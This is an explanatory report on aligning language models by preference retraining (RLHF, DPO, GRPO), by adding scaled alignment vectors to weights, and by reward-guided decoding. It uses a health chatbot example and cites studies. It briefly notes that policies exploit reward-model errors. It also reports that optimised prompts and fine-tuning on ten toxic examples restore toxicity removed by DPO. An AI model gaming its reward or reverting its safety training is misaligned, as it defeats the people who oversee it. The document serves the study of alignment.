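# Aligning language models by editing weights, by retraining, and by reward-guided decoding

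## What the three methods change, and the goal they share

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. Alignment means bringing a model's behaviour closer to what people want, whether they are its users or the organisation that runs it. Apart from writing instructions into the prompt, developers have three main ways to do this. They can retrain the model on records of which replies people preferred. They can edit its weights, the numbers inside the model, by calculating a change and adding it. Or they can use reward-guided decoding, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model that scores text to influence each step as the reply is generated.

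A public health service might have a chatbot that tends to answer with a confident yes and a dose when someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The service would prefer a general explanation and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. *MEAV* (Shahriar, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from AWS AI Labs that argues for weight editing, starts from nearly the same case. A healthcare provider may need detailed answers for its professionals, while a public forum wants general ones that readers are less likely to misunderstand. The same model may therefore have to behave differently for different customers.

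### How a model produces a reply

A model is a long list of numbers learned in training. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and are written as θ. Mistral-7B, the model that Shahriar and colleagues edit, has about seven billion of them.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be one token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, or the internal state. The model computes new activations for each text it processes, using the same weights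 every time.

At the top of the stack the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the chatbot has written "You" so far, and only "can", "should" and "must" could plausibly come next, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A decoding procedure, which is ordinary code outside the model, picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw from these odds, and attaches it to the text. The longer text goes back in at the bottom and the whole computation runs again. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the loop as a chain of decisions in which each token is an action and the next state is just the old text with that token on the end. It stops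 at a special end token or at a length limit. The part of the reply written so far is the prefix, and the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the prefix before it:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · π(y_3|x, y_1, y_2) · …

Retraining changes the weights θ. The health service gathers examples of cautious and incautious replies, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps until cautious replies become more likely. "Should" may then score higher than "can" because the weights that compute the logits have changed.

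Weight editing also changes θ, and an edited model runs exactly as a retrained one does. Unlike retraining, editing computes a change Δ separately and adds it to the weights, giving θ + Δ.

Reward-guided decoding changes the decoding code and leaves the weights θ as they were. Given the same prefix, the model still assigns "can" a probability of 0.67, and "should" ranks above it only because of the second model's score. If the service switches off the second model, the old behaviour returns at the next token.

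### Preference pairs and the reward model

The service's wishes have to reach the model as data, usually as preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to one prompt with one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. A nurse who would need ten minutes to write a good reply about ibuprofen can say in a few seconds which of two drafts is safer.

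Labellers disagree with one another, though, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn such noisy choices into scores. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

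Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If two replies have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either. A reply that leads by one point is preferred with probability 73 per cent, and one that leads by two points with probability 88 per cent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each reply's score plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this assumption gives exactly the formula.

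This model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every reply to the ibuprofen question would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Scores on a single scale also can't reproduce some patterns of preference, such as when most of a panel prefers A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. And when hospital doctors and worried patients label the same pairs, the fitted scores blend the two groups' preferences and may suit neither group.

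A reward model is a network that learns to produce r. Its builders typically take an existing language model and attach a small layer that reads the activations at the last token and outputs one number. They then train it on preference pairs to minimise

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the other one. The loss falls as the preferred reply's lead grows. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, stresses that the resulting score belongs to a complete reply. That suits retraining, but it is awkward for guided decoding, which needs a verdict while most of the reply is still missing. Still, one reward model can do several jobs: Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, list training, the selection of training data and decoding among its uses.

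### More reward, at a price for moving away

It would be natural to look for the model whose replies score highest. The trouble is that a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people behind it. If it has learned from the nurses that caution scores well, the highest-scoring chatbot might answer every question, including one about opening hours, by telling the user to see a doctor. The usual goal therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

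maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the replies that the new model π gives. The base model is the model as it stood before the alignment step, and π_ref is its probability distribution over replies. It has normally had some training in answering questions already; without that, in the RLHF Book's example, a model asked for the capital of France may carry on by asking for the capital of Germany. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

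KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as π gives more probability to replies that are unlikely under the base model. The number β sets the penalty's weight, so a small β lets π move further from the base model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, adds that the high-scoring answers found by a search without the penalty may well exploit the reward model's errors.

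This problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users during decoding, derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each reply as a variable, with the condition that they sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every reply,

r(x,y) − β(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + μ = 0,

where μ is the multiplier that enforces the condition. Solving for π(y|x) leaves

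π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

or π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies and makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is strictly concave for positive β, so there is no other maximum. In words, each reply keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. A reply that the base model could never give stays impossible, whatever its score.

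Suppose the chatbot had just three possible replies to the ibuprofen question, and β = 1:

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident yes, with a dose | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| General explanation | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Explanation, and advice to ask a pharmacist | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to 2.79, which is Z, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The reply that was least likely is now the most likely, but the others are still possible. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the divergence from the base model is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the unchanged model. A chatbot that always gave the third reply would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 1.61 would reduce the objective to 0.39.

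With β at 0.5, the probabilities become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. With β at 5, they are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, close to their starting values. Adding ten points to all three rewards doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by Z.

### How the methods relate to this target

A real language model has far more than three possible replies. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different strings of a hundred tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. Nobody can compute that sum, so every practical method approximates. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) describe two approaches in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*. Developers can use the reward model to choose among the base model's candidate replies, or they can transfer what the reward model has learned into the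 base model's weights and then discard the reward model.

Retraining takes the route through the weights. It does so either by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model against the reward model's score, or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the solution above to train on the pairs directly. Reward-guided decoding keeps the reward model and applies it to candidate tokens. The two look very different in operation, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper about alignment during decoding, works with a generalised form of the distribution that many reinforcement-learning methods pursue. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so that zero means no change from the base model.)

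The methods overlap for a deeper reason than shared notation. Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proves that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and divergence must end up close to the optimal distribution. Reward here means the reward model's score, so if that score doesn't reflect what patients need, all the methods that achieve high scores will be wrong in much the same way.

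Weight editing is connected to the target less directly, because θ + Δ contains no reward and no β. An edit is directed at the target only if Δ comes from a model trained towards it. Shahriar and colleagues train a model with a form of DPO, then subtract the base weights to get what they call an alignment vector. Adding the full vector back to the base weights reproduces the trained model exactly, so the edited model approximates π* as closely as the trained one did.

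Other edits are not derived this way. *LLM-VA* (2026) identifies one direction in the activations that tracks the decision to answer and another that tracks the judgement that a request is harmless, then changes the weights by formula so that the two line up. This may make a chatbot refuse more sensibly, but there is no reason to expect the edit to produce the tilted distribution, so it has to be justified by how the edited model behaves.

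Retraining does not always follow the formula either. According to the RLHF Book, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026. But Lambert notes in *Course on RLHF and post-training* that developers often dropped it for reasoning models, where rewards come from checking answers. The shared goal applies to alignment with preferences, where the reward is an imperfect model of what people prefer.

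### Two meanings of model editing

Most research called "model editing" is about facts. For example, if the health service's telephone number changes, an engineer may want to replace the old number in the model without disturbing anything else. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) lists three goals for such an edit: the model gives the new answer (efficacy), keeps its unrelated knowledge and abilities (locality), and applies the new fact to questions that the edit didn't include (generalization). The best-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, belong to this line of work, as *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) notes. That paper instead uses editing to transfer an expert's way of judging.

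Making a chatbot more cautious changes its general behaviour. The change should show in thousands of replies on subjects that nobody listed beforehand, so a test built around one corrected fact is a poor measure of it. From here on, this report discusses editing in this behavioural sense.

Some authors use the term "model editing" even more broadly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) include activation steering in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. Steering adds a fixed vector v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. It is not a weight edit because the weights do not change.

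### What each method needs

Shahriar and colleagues argue for their method on the grounds that retraining methods need a new training run whenever preferences change, and that methods that act during decoding typically need the reward model at every step. But their own method also needs a retrained model before it can produce its first edit.

| Method | Before use | At each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by RLHF | Preference pairs, a reward model, further prompts, gradient training | The retrained model |
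| Retraining by DPO | Preference pairs, gradient training with the base model for reference | The retrained model |
| Weight edit by subtraction | The base model and a retrained version of it | The edited model |
| Weight edit by formula | Activations recorded on example prompts | The edited model |
| Reward-guided decoding | A reward model, usually trained on preference pairs | The base model and the reward model together |

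## Retraining on preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its best-known form with InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. Later work has mostly simplified these steps rather than replaced them.

### RLHF step by step

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and gradient descent trained GPT-3 to predict those replies token by token. The resulting model is the base model π_ref for the later steps.

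Next, labellers ranked several of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings.

The third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights. Ordinary gradient descent isn't enough alone, because a reply is a series of token choices. A slight change to a weight either leaves a chosen token as it was or swaps it for another, so the score doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Training has to sample replies and make the ones that score well more likely.

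The score it uses already contains the penalty for moving away from the base model:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In the ibuprofen example with β = 1, the model starts out equal to the base model, so there is no penalty and the three replies score 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 0.70. The confident yes scores below the average and loses probability, while the other two gain. As the pharmacist reply becomes more common, its penalty grows. Once the probabilities reach their optimal values of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, all three replies score 1.03. Each score now equals the average, so training stops changing the probabilities.

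PPO works on single tokens, and for that it needs an estimate of how well a reply is going before it ends. A value model supplies one: it reads the prefix and predicts the final score. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is the advantage A, and PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is a token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. Suppose "should" had a probability of 0.24 and turned out well. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the model gets no further credit for raising it past 0.29 until it has written fresh replies. One lucky batch therefore can't move it far.

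PPO thus keeps four models in memory: the policy (the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained), the frozen base model, the reward model and the value model. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the reward model helps train both the policy and the value model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several replies to one prompt and calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the reply's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the best has an advantage of about 1.4 and the two that scored 1 have an advantage of zero.

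After this training, labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The training also lowered scores on some public benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. They acknowledge that the model learned mostly the preferences of their 40 contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

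### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization starts from the exact solution of the shared objective, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). RLHF reads this from right to left, from a reward to the best model. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The incomputable Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the score difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

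P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β · log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The three-reply example confirms this. The log-ratio is 0.97 for the pharmacist reply and −1.03 for the confident yes, and the difference of 2 equals the gap between their rewards.

All that remains is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and to ask for the weights that make the labellers' choices most probable. The DPO loss for one pair is

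L = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the earlier reward-model loss with the score replaced by a log-ratio multiplied by β, which acts as an implicit reward. When training begins, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, value model or sampling loop, since the model generates no text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. It still needs preference pairs, gradient descent through the whole model, and the base model's probabilities for the replies. Because the replies are fixed, a developer can compute these probabilities once and store them.

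The replies in the preference pairs are fixed and usually come from the base model, so they become less representative of what the model would write as training changes its weights. The loss also constrains only the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. If the probability of the preferred reply falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and that of the rejected reply falls from 0.50 to 0.10, the loss with β = 1 drops from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer that the nurses liked. The probability lost by both replies has shifted to text that no labeller saw.

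Several variants change the data or the number of models:

| Method | What it trains on | Models needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | New replies, scored by a reward model | Model in training, base model, reward model, value model |
| GRPO | Groups of new replies, scored by a reward model or an automatic check | Model in training; a reward model and the base model in some set-ups |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Model in training, base model |
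| KTO | Single replies, each marked as good or bad | Model in training, base model |
| SimPO, ORPO | Preference pairs | Model in training |

### What noisy labels do

Suppose labellers prefer one reply by two points on a log-odds scale, so that 88 per cent of careful judgements favour it. If one label in five is flipped at random, only 73 per cent of the recorded labels will favour it, and a model that fits those labels will estimate the gap at about one point instead of two. Random errors like these weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it, provided there are enough labels for each kind of comparison.

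With few labels, individual mistakes matter more, because the loss gives more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label. The gradient for each pair is weighted by σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. A pair that the model ranks in agreement with the label by two points gets a weight of 0.12, while one that it ranks the opposite way by two points gets 0.88, about seven times as much. This weighting is sensible when labels are right, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model's text degenerate, but it also concentrates training on wrong labels. The reward-model loss in RLHF has the same form and so the same weakness.

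Labeling errors in the same direction don't average out. If hurried nurses tend to pick the longer draft, either method will train the model to favor length as if it were safety, and more labels from the same nurses will reinforce the mistake.

### Preference training in released models

*Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models from MBZUAI, Cerebras and Inception, lists both DPO and GRPO for preference alignment. This is the last stage of training for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The report shows that developers can use both preference pairs and sampling, though one release can't show how common the combination is.

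GRPO is popular largely because of its use in reasoning models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calls it the dominant algorithm for these models. Much of the recent evidence on how reinforcement learning changes weights comes from training them with automatic checks instead of a reward model, so applying it to preference training requires some care.

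### How many weights change

To make an alignment vector, it helps to know how preference training changes the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and its relatives. They found that only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed. In Tulu 3, an open model, DPO left 81 per cent of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version and 95 per cent in the 70-billion version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

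Nearly every weight matrix contained some changed weights, and the changes were close to full rank, meaning that no small set of directions could describe them. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run while freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model matched the first to within 0.0001 on every weight and scored slightly better on average across five tests.

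Later work suggests that preference training acts on much more of the network than the changes in its stored weights indicate. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, but at a typical learning rate of 0.000003, one training step moves it by about 1/26 of that. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the BF16 values stayed the same. The optimiser's full-precision copy accumulates the small changes, and some eventually grow large enough to appear in BF16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a paper on copying weights between machines, likewise describes updates that can change nearly every full-precision weight while about 99 per cent of the BF16 copy looks unchanged.

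Those figures are for single steps. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at whole training runs and replaced Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed threshold with one that scales with each weight. By this measure, between 36 and 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't attribute all of it to rounding, however, because five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict.

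The training data also affect how many weights change. DPO changed more than 90 per cent of the weights in Zephyr-7B, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to training on replies unlike the model's own. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run, by contrast, barely altered the number of weights that changed. Preference training often visibly changes only a small share of the weights, but this isn't a property of the DPO loss, and it doesn't mean that the other weights played no part.

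### What the changes do inside the network

We can't tell whether an unwanted behaviour has gone by counting weights. Most detailed studies of this question look at toxic language, which is easy to provoke and score. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.

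Their analysis treats each feed-forward layer as a collection of neurons:

output = Σ_i f(k_i · x) · v_i

How closely the incoming activations x match a neuron's key vector k_i determines how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron then adds its value vector v_i to the model's internal state. To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the activations. The classifier gave them a toxic direction, and they looked for value vectors that pointed the same way. Some of these vectors clearly raised the probability of swear words.

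DPO cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic value vectors barely changed, and neither did any other part of the network. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset in the activations x that steered them away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons fired less. To test this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The published version of the study also covers Llama2-7b.

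Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that the weights barely move but dispute how much the toxic neurons explain. They took four models that had not been trained for safety, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and set chosen neurons to their post-DPO activations. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons in this way produced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's full effect. In Llama it reduced toxicity only from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO reached 0.241. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Roughly half of the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, and these shifts largely cancelled, leaving a net reduction. In both accounts the model keeps its capacity for toxic text after DPO, but on the evidence of Yang and colleagues, no small group of neurons explains the improvement.

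If the capacity for toxic text survives, a model can be trained against it directly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPO. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO and adds a small classifier that predicts from each token's activations whether they belong to the toxic or the harmless continuation. REPO trains the classifier to predict correctly and the language model to make those predictions fail. A second loss, a KL term, keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original ones, since the model could otherwise defeat the classifier by turning all its activations into noise.

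REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, mostly from the middle layers upwards. Its changes to the activations fell mainly on the toxic tokens in the late layers, whereas DPO's were weaker and spread over more tokens and layers. REPO's learning rate was two to five times DPO's, which may explain part of the difference in the weights. Even under REPO, the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons kept nearly their old directions, so the erasure is far more visible in the activations than in those weights.

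It did make the result harder to undo. These are toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium, which scored 0.513 before any training:

| | REPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.206 | 0.224 |
| After further training on ten toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 |
| With prompts optimised to bring the behaviour back | 0.208 | 0.660 |
| With the direction of the change removed from the activations | 0.308 | 0.315 |

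The advantage is very large against optimised prompts but almost vanishes when the direction is removed. On Gemma-2B, the largest model that Sepahvand and colleagues tried, DPO held up much better, with its score rising only from 0.244 to 0.269 under the optimised prompts. Their argument that DPO merely suppresses behaviour therefore depends most on results from a very small model. Toxicity may also be an easy target because a handful of words identifies it. A chatbot's overconfidence about medicines has no such vocabulary, so a classifier may find much less to erase.

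Preference-training algorithms also differ in how they change a model internally, so DPO shouldn't be treated as typical. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six algorithms to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected replies by their activations. KTO and GRPO made this easier, PPO and SimPO changed it little, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models. Most of the trained models scored close to their starting points on a general test of conversation, so similar behaviour can go with different internal changes. The exception was ORPO, which cut Llama-3.2's score from 6.33 to 2.12, so its internal effects on that model may reflect a failed run more than the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues trained only small matrices added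 to the attention layers, so their results may not hold for training that updates every weight.

### Why a changed preference means another run

Suppose the health service decides that its own nurses should get exact doses after all. The retrained chatbot has no caution setting that an engineer can turn down. It learned the old preference through many small gradient updates to its weights, along with everything else it learned from the preference pairs, and the effects of that preference are spread across the network.

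With DPO the labels are part of the loss, so the service has to supply new labels and train again. Relabelling the old pairs may not be enough. If none of the old replies was a good detailed answer, the model can't learn from the new labels what one looks like, so someone has to produce new replies first. With RLHF, the service collects new comparisons, trains a new reward model on them, and then trains a new policy, which is the cycle Ouyang and colleagues describe for improving InstructGPT. Changing only β requires no new labels but still requires a new training run, because each value of β has a different best model.

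The service must also choose whether to retrain from the base model, losing whatever else the chatbot learned in the first run, or from the cautious chatbot, which then becomes the new π_ref. In the three-reply example, the cautious chatbot gives the answer with a dose only 18 per cent of the time, down from 50, and the KL penalty now penalises any shift back towards 50.

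## Editing by adding the difference between two models

If the health service only wants a milder or stronger version of what its chatbot has already learned, it may not need another training run. It has the weights from before and after preference training, and the difference between them is called the alignment vector. Adding half of this vector to the old weights gives a model whose weights are halfway between the two. Adding more than the whole vector moves the weights further in the same direction than training did.

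### Task arithmetic

The technique comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They call the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Multiplying the vector τ by a number λ and adding the result to the weights θ gives the edited model, θ + λτ. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way, which should make the model worse at the task.

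Subtracting the difference between two models is useful when the fine-tuned model has learned bad behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from the original's 4.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the direction of the edit mattered. Fine-tuning on harmless comments, the more obvious remedy, left 1.8 per cent of outputs toxic.

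Ilharco and colleagues also added together the vectors for pairs of image-recognition tasks in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The resulting models kept an average of 98.9 per cent of the specialised models' accuracy. The best model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2 per cent. Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another, which may be why they interfered so little. The arithmetic requires models with the same architecture, and in all these experiments the models also shared a starting point.

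An alignment vector applies the same subtraction to preference training:

θ_AV = θ_aligned − θ_base

θ_edited = θ_base + λθ_AV

One number, the edit strength λ, scales all seven billion changes. If training moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0203, its entry in the vector is 0.0003, and an edit with λ = −1 changes the original weight to 0.0197.

### Why scaling the change can work

A model's output depends on its weights through many layers of non-linear steps, so half the change in weights need not produce half the change in behaviour. Over a short enough distance, though, any smooth function is close to a straight line. If Δ is the alignment vector and θ the base weights, the log-probability of a reply y is

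log π_{θ+λΔ}(y|x) ≈ log π_θ(y|x) + λ g·Δ + ½λ² ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the reply's log-probability is to each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how that sensitivity changes as the weights change. When λ is small, the last term is negligible, and each reply's log-probability changes in proportion to λ, at a rate g·Δ that depends on the reply. Preference training should make this rate higher for preferred replies than for rejected ones.

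Suppose training gave the three-reply chatbot exactly the optimal probabilities for β = 1. The log-odds of the pharmacist reply against the confident yes then rose from −0.92 to 1.08. If the log-odds change linearly with the strength λ, they equal −0.92 + 2λ. With λ = 0.5, the three replies have probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. With λ = 2, they have probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as retraining with β = 0.5 would have given. As long as the change stays linear, doubling λ has the same effect as halving β, so the service gets a range of KL penalties from one training run.

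The squared term limits how far this goes, since it is 100 times larger at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1. Between 0 and 1 there is at least a working model at each end, but outside that range the edit produces a model that nobody has trained. Using a negative λ reverses the vector but not the squared term, because λ² is still positive. If the two terms change some log-odds by +2 and −0.5 at λ = 1, they change them by −2 and −0.5 at λ = −1. A reversed vector also makes certain replies less likely without specifying what the model should write instead.

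How straight the line is seems to depend on the kind of training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, followed models through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For over 70 per cent of weights, a straight line explained more than 70 per cent of the movement during training, and the log-probabilities of tokens behaved similarly. In supervised fine-tuning of the same model, a straight line typically explained about 40 per cent of a weight's movement. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy reward, which lets only the most consistent direction accumulate. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, with an error bound that grows with the distance moved and with its square. They didn't study DPO, but *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement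 Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) relies on earlier findings that DPO also moves a model's logits roughly in a straight line.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested strengths above 1 in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They moved twelve open models trained by DPO or RLHF further along their own alignment vectors, trying λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and choosing the best value for each with a reward model. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points after a correction for answer length. For most of these models, the best strength was evidently above 1.

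Extrapolating further eventually stops helping, and it magnifies anything else the model learned in training. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20 per cent of a preference dataset and then extrapolated, its win rate rose from 12.9 to 21.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for a model trained on all the data. With 40 per cent of the data, the gain was only two points, and even a small extrapolation made the answers much longer. They suspect that this model had learned to favour length, since the preferred replies in the dataset were usually longer. Extrapolation also failed between separately trained models, where the second had not started from the first.

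Even when adding vectors works, the linear approximation explains only part of the improvement. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, replaced a CLIP model with its exact first-order approximation and added the vectors for eight tasks. Average accuracy rose from 48.4 to 57.1 per cent, less than half the improvement that the same vectors produced in the real model, which reached 71.4 per cent. The approximation is therefore a reason to try scaling a vector, but the safe range of λ has to be found by testing.

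### MEAV's data and training

The MEAV study tests this kind of scaling as a way to control how much expertise a model shows. Shahriar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude-3-Sonnet write 38,241 questions in the voices of invented people, such as a retired coach with a stiff knee. They report 13,000 medical, 12,374 financial and 12,867 legal questions, although the two sources listed for the medical questions total only 12,000.

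Claude then wrote three answers to each question. The expert answer gives detailed advice on the person's situation, the generic answer offers common knowledge and suggests seeing a professional, and the avoidance answer politely declines to help. Shahriar and colleagues asked Claude to vary the lengths randomly, because expert answers otherwise tended to be longest. Three co-authors sorted a small sample into the three levels and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they mistook about one in six expert answers for generic ones.

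Shahriar and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and ran DPO once per domain with β = 0.1, ranking expert answers above generic ones and generic ones above avoidance. They used the IPO variant of the loss, which aims for a fixed gap between two replies instead of an ever larger one. They then subtracted the base weights from each trained model's weights to get one vector per domain. No run taught the model to prefer declining a question, so any avoidance has to come from a negative λ.

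Their main measure doesn't involve generating text. For each test question, the edited model assigns a probability to every token of the three stored answers. The measure takes the average log-probability per token and records which answer scores highest:

score(y) = (1/T) Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),
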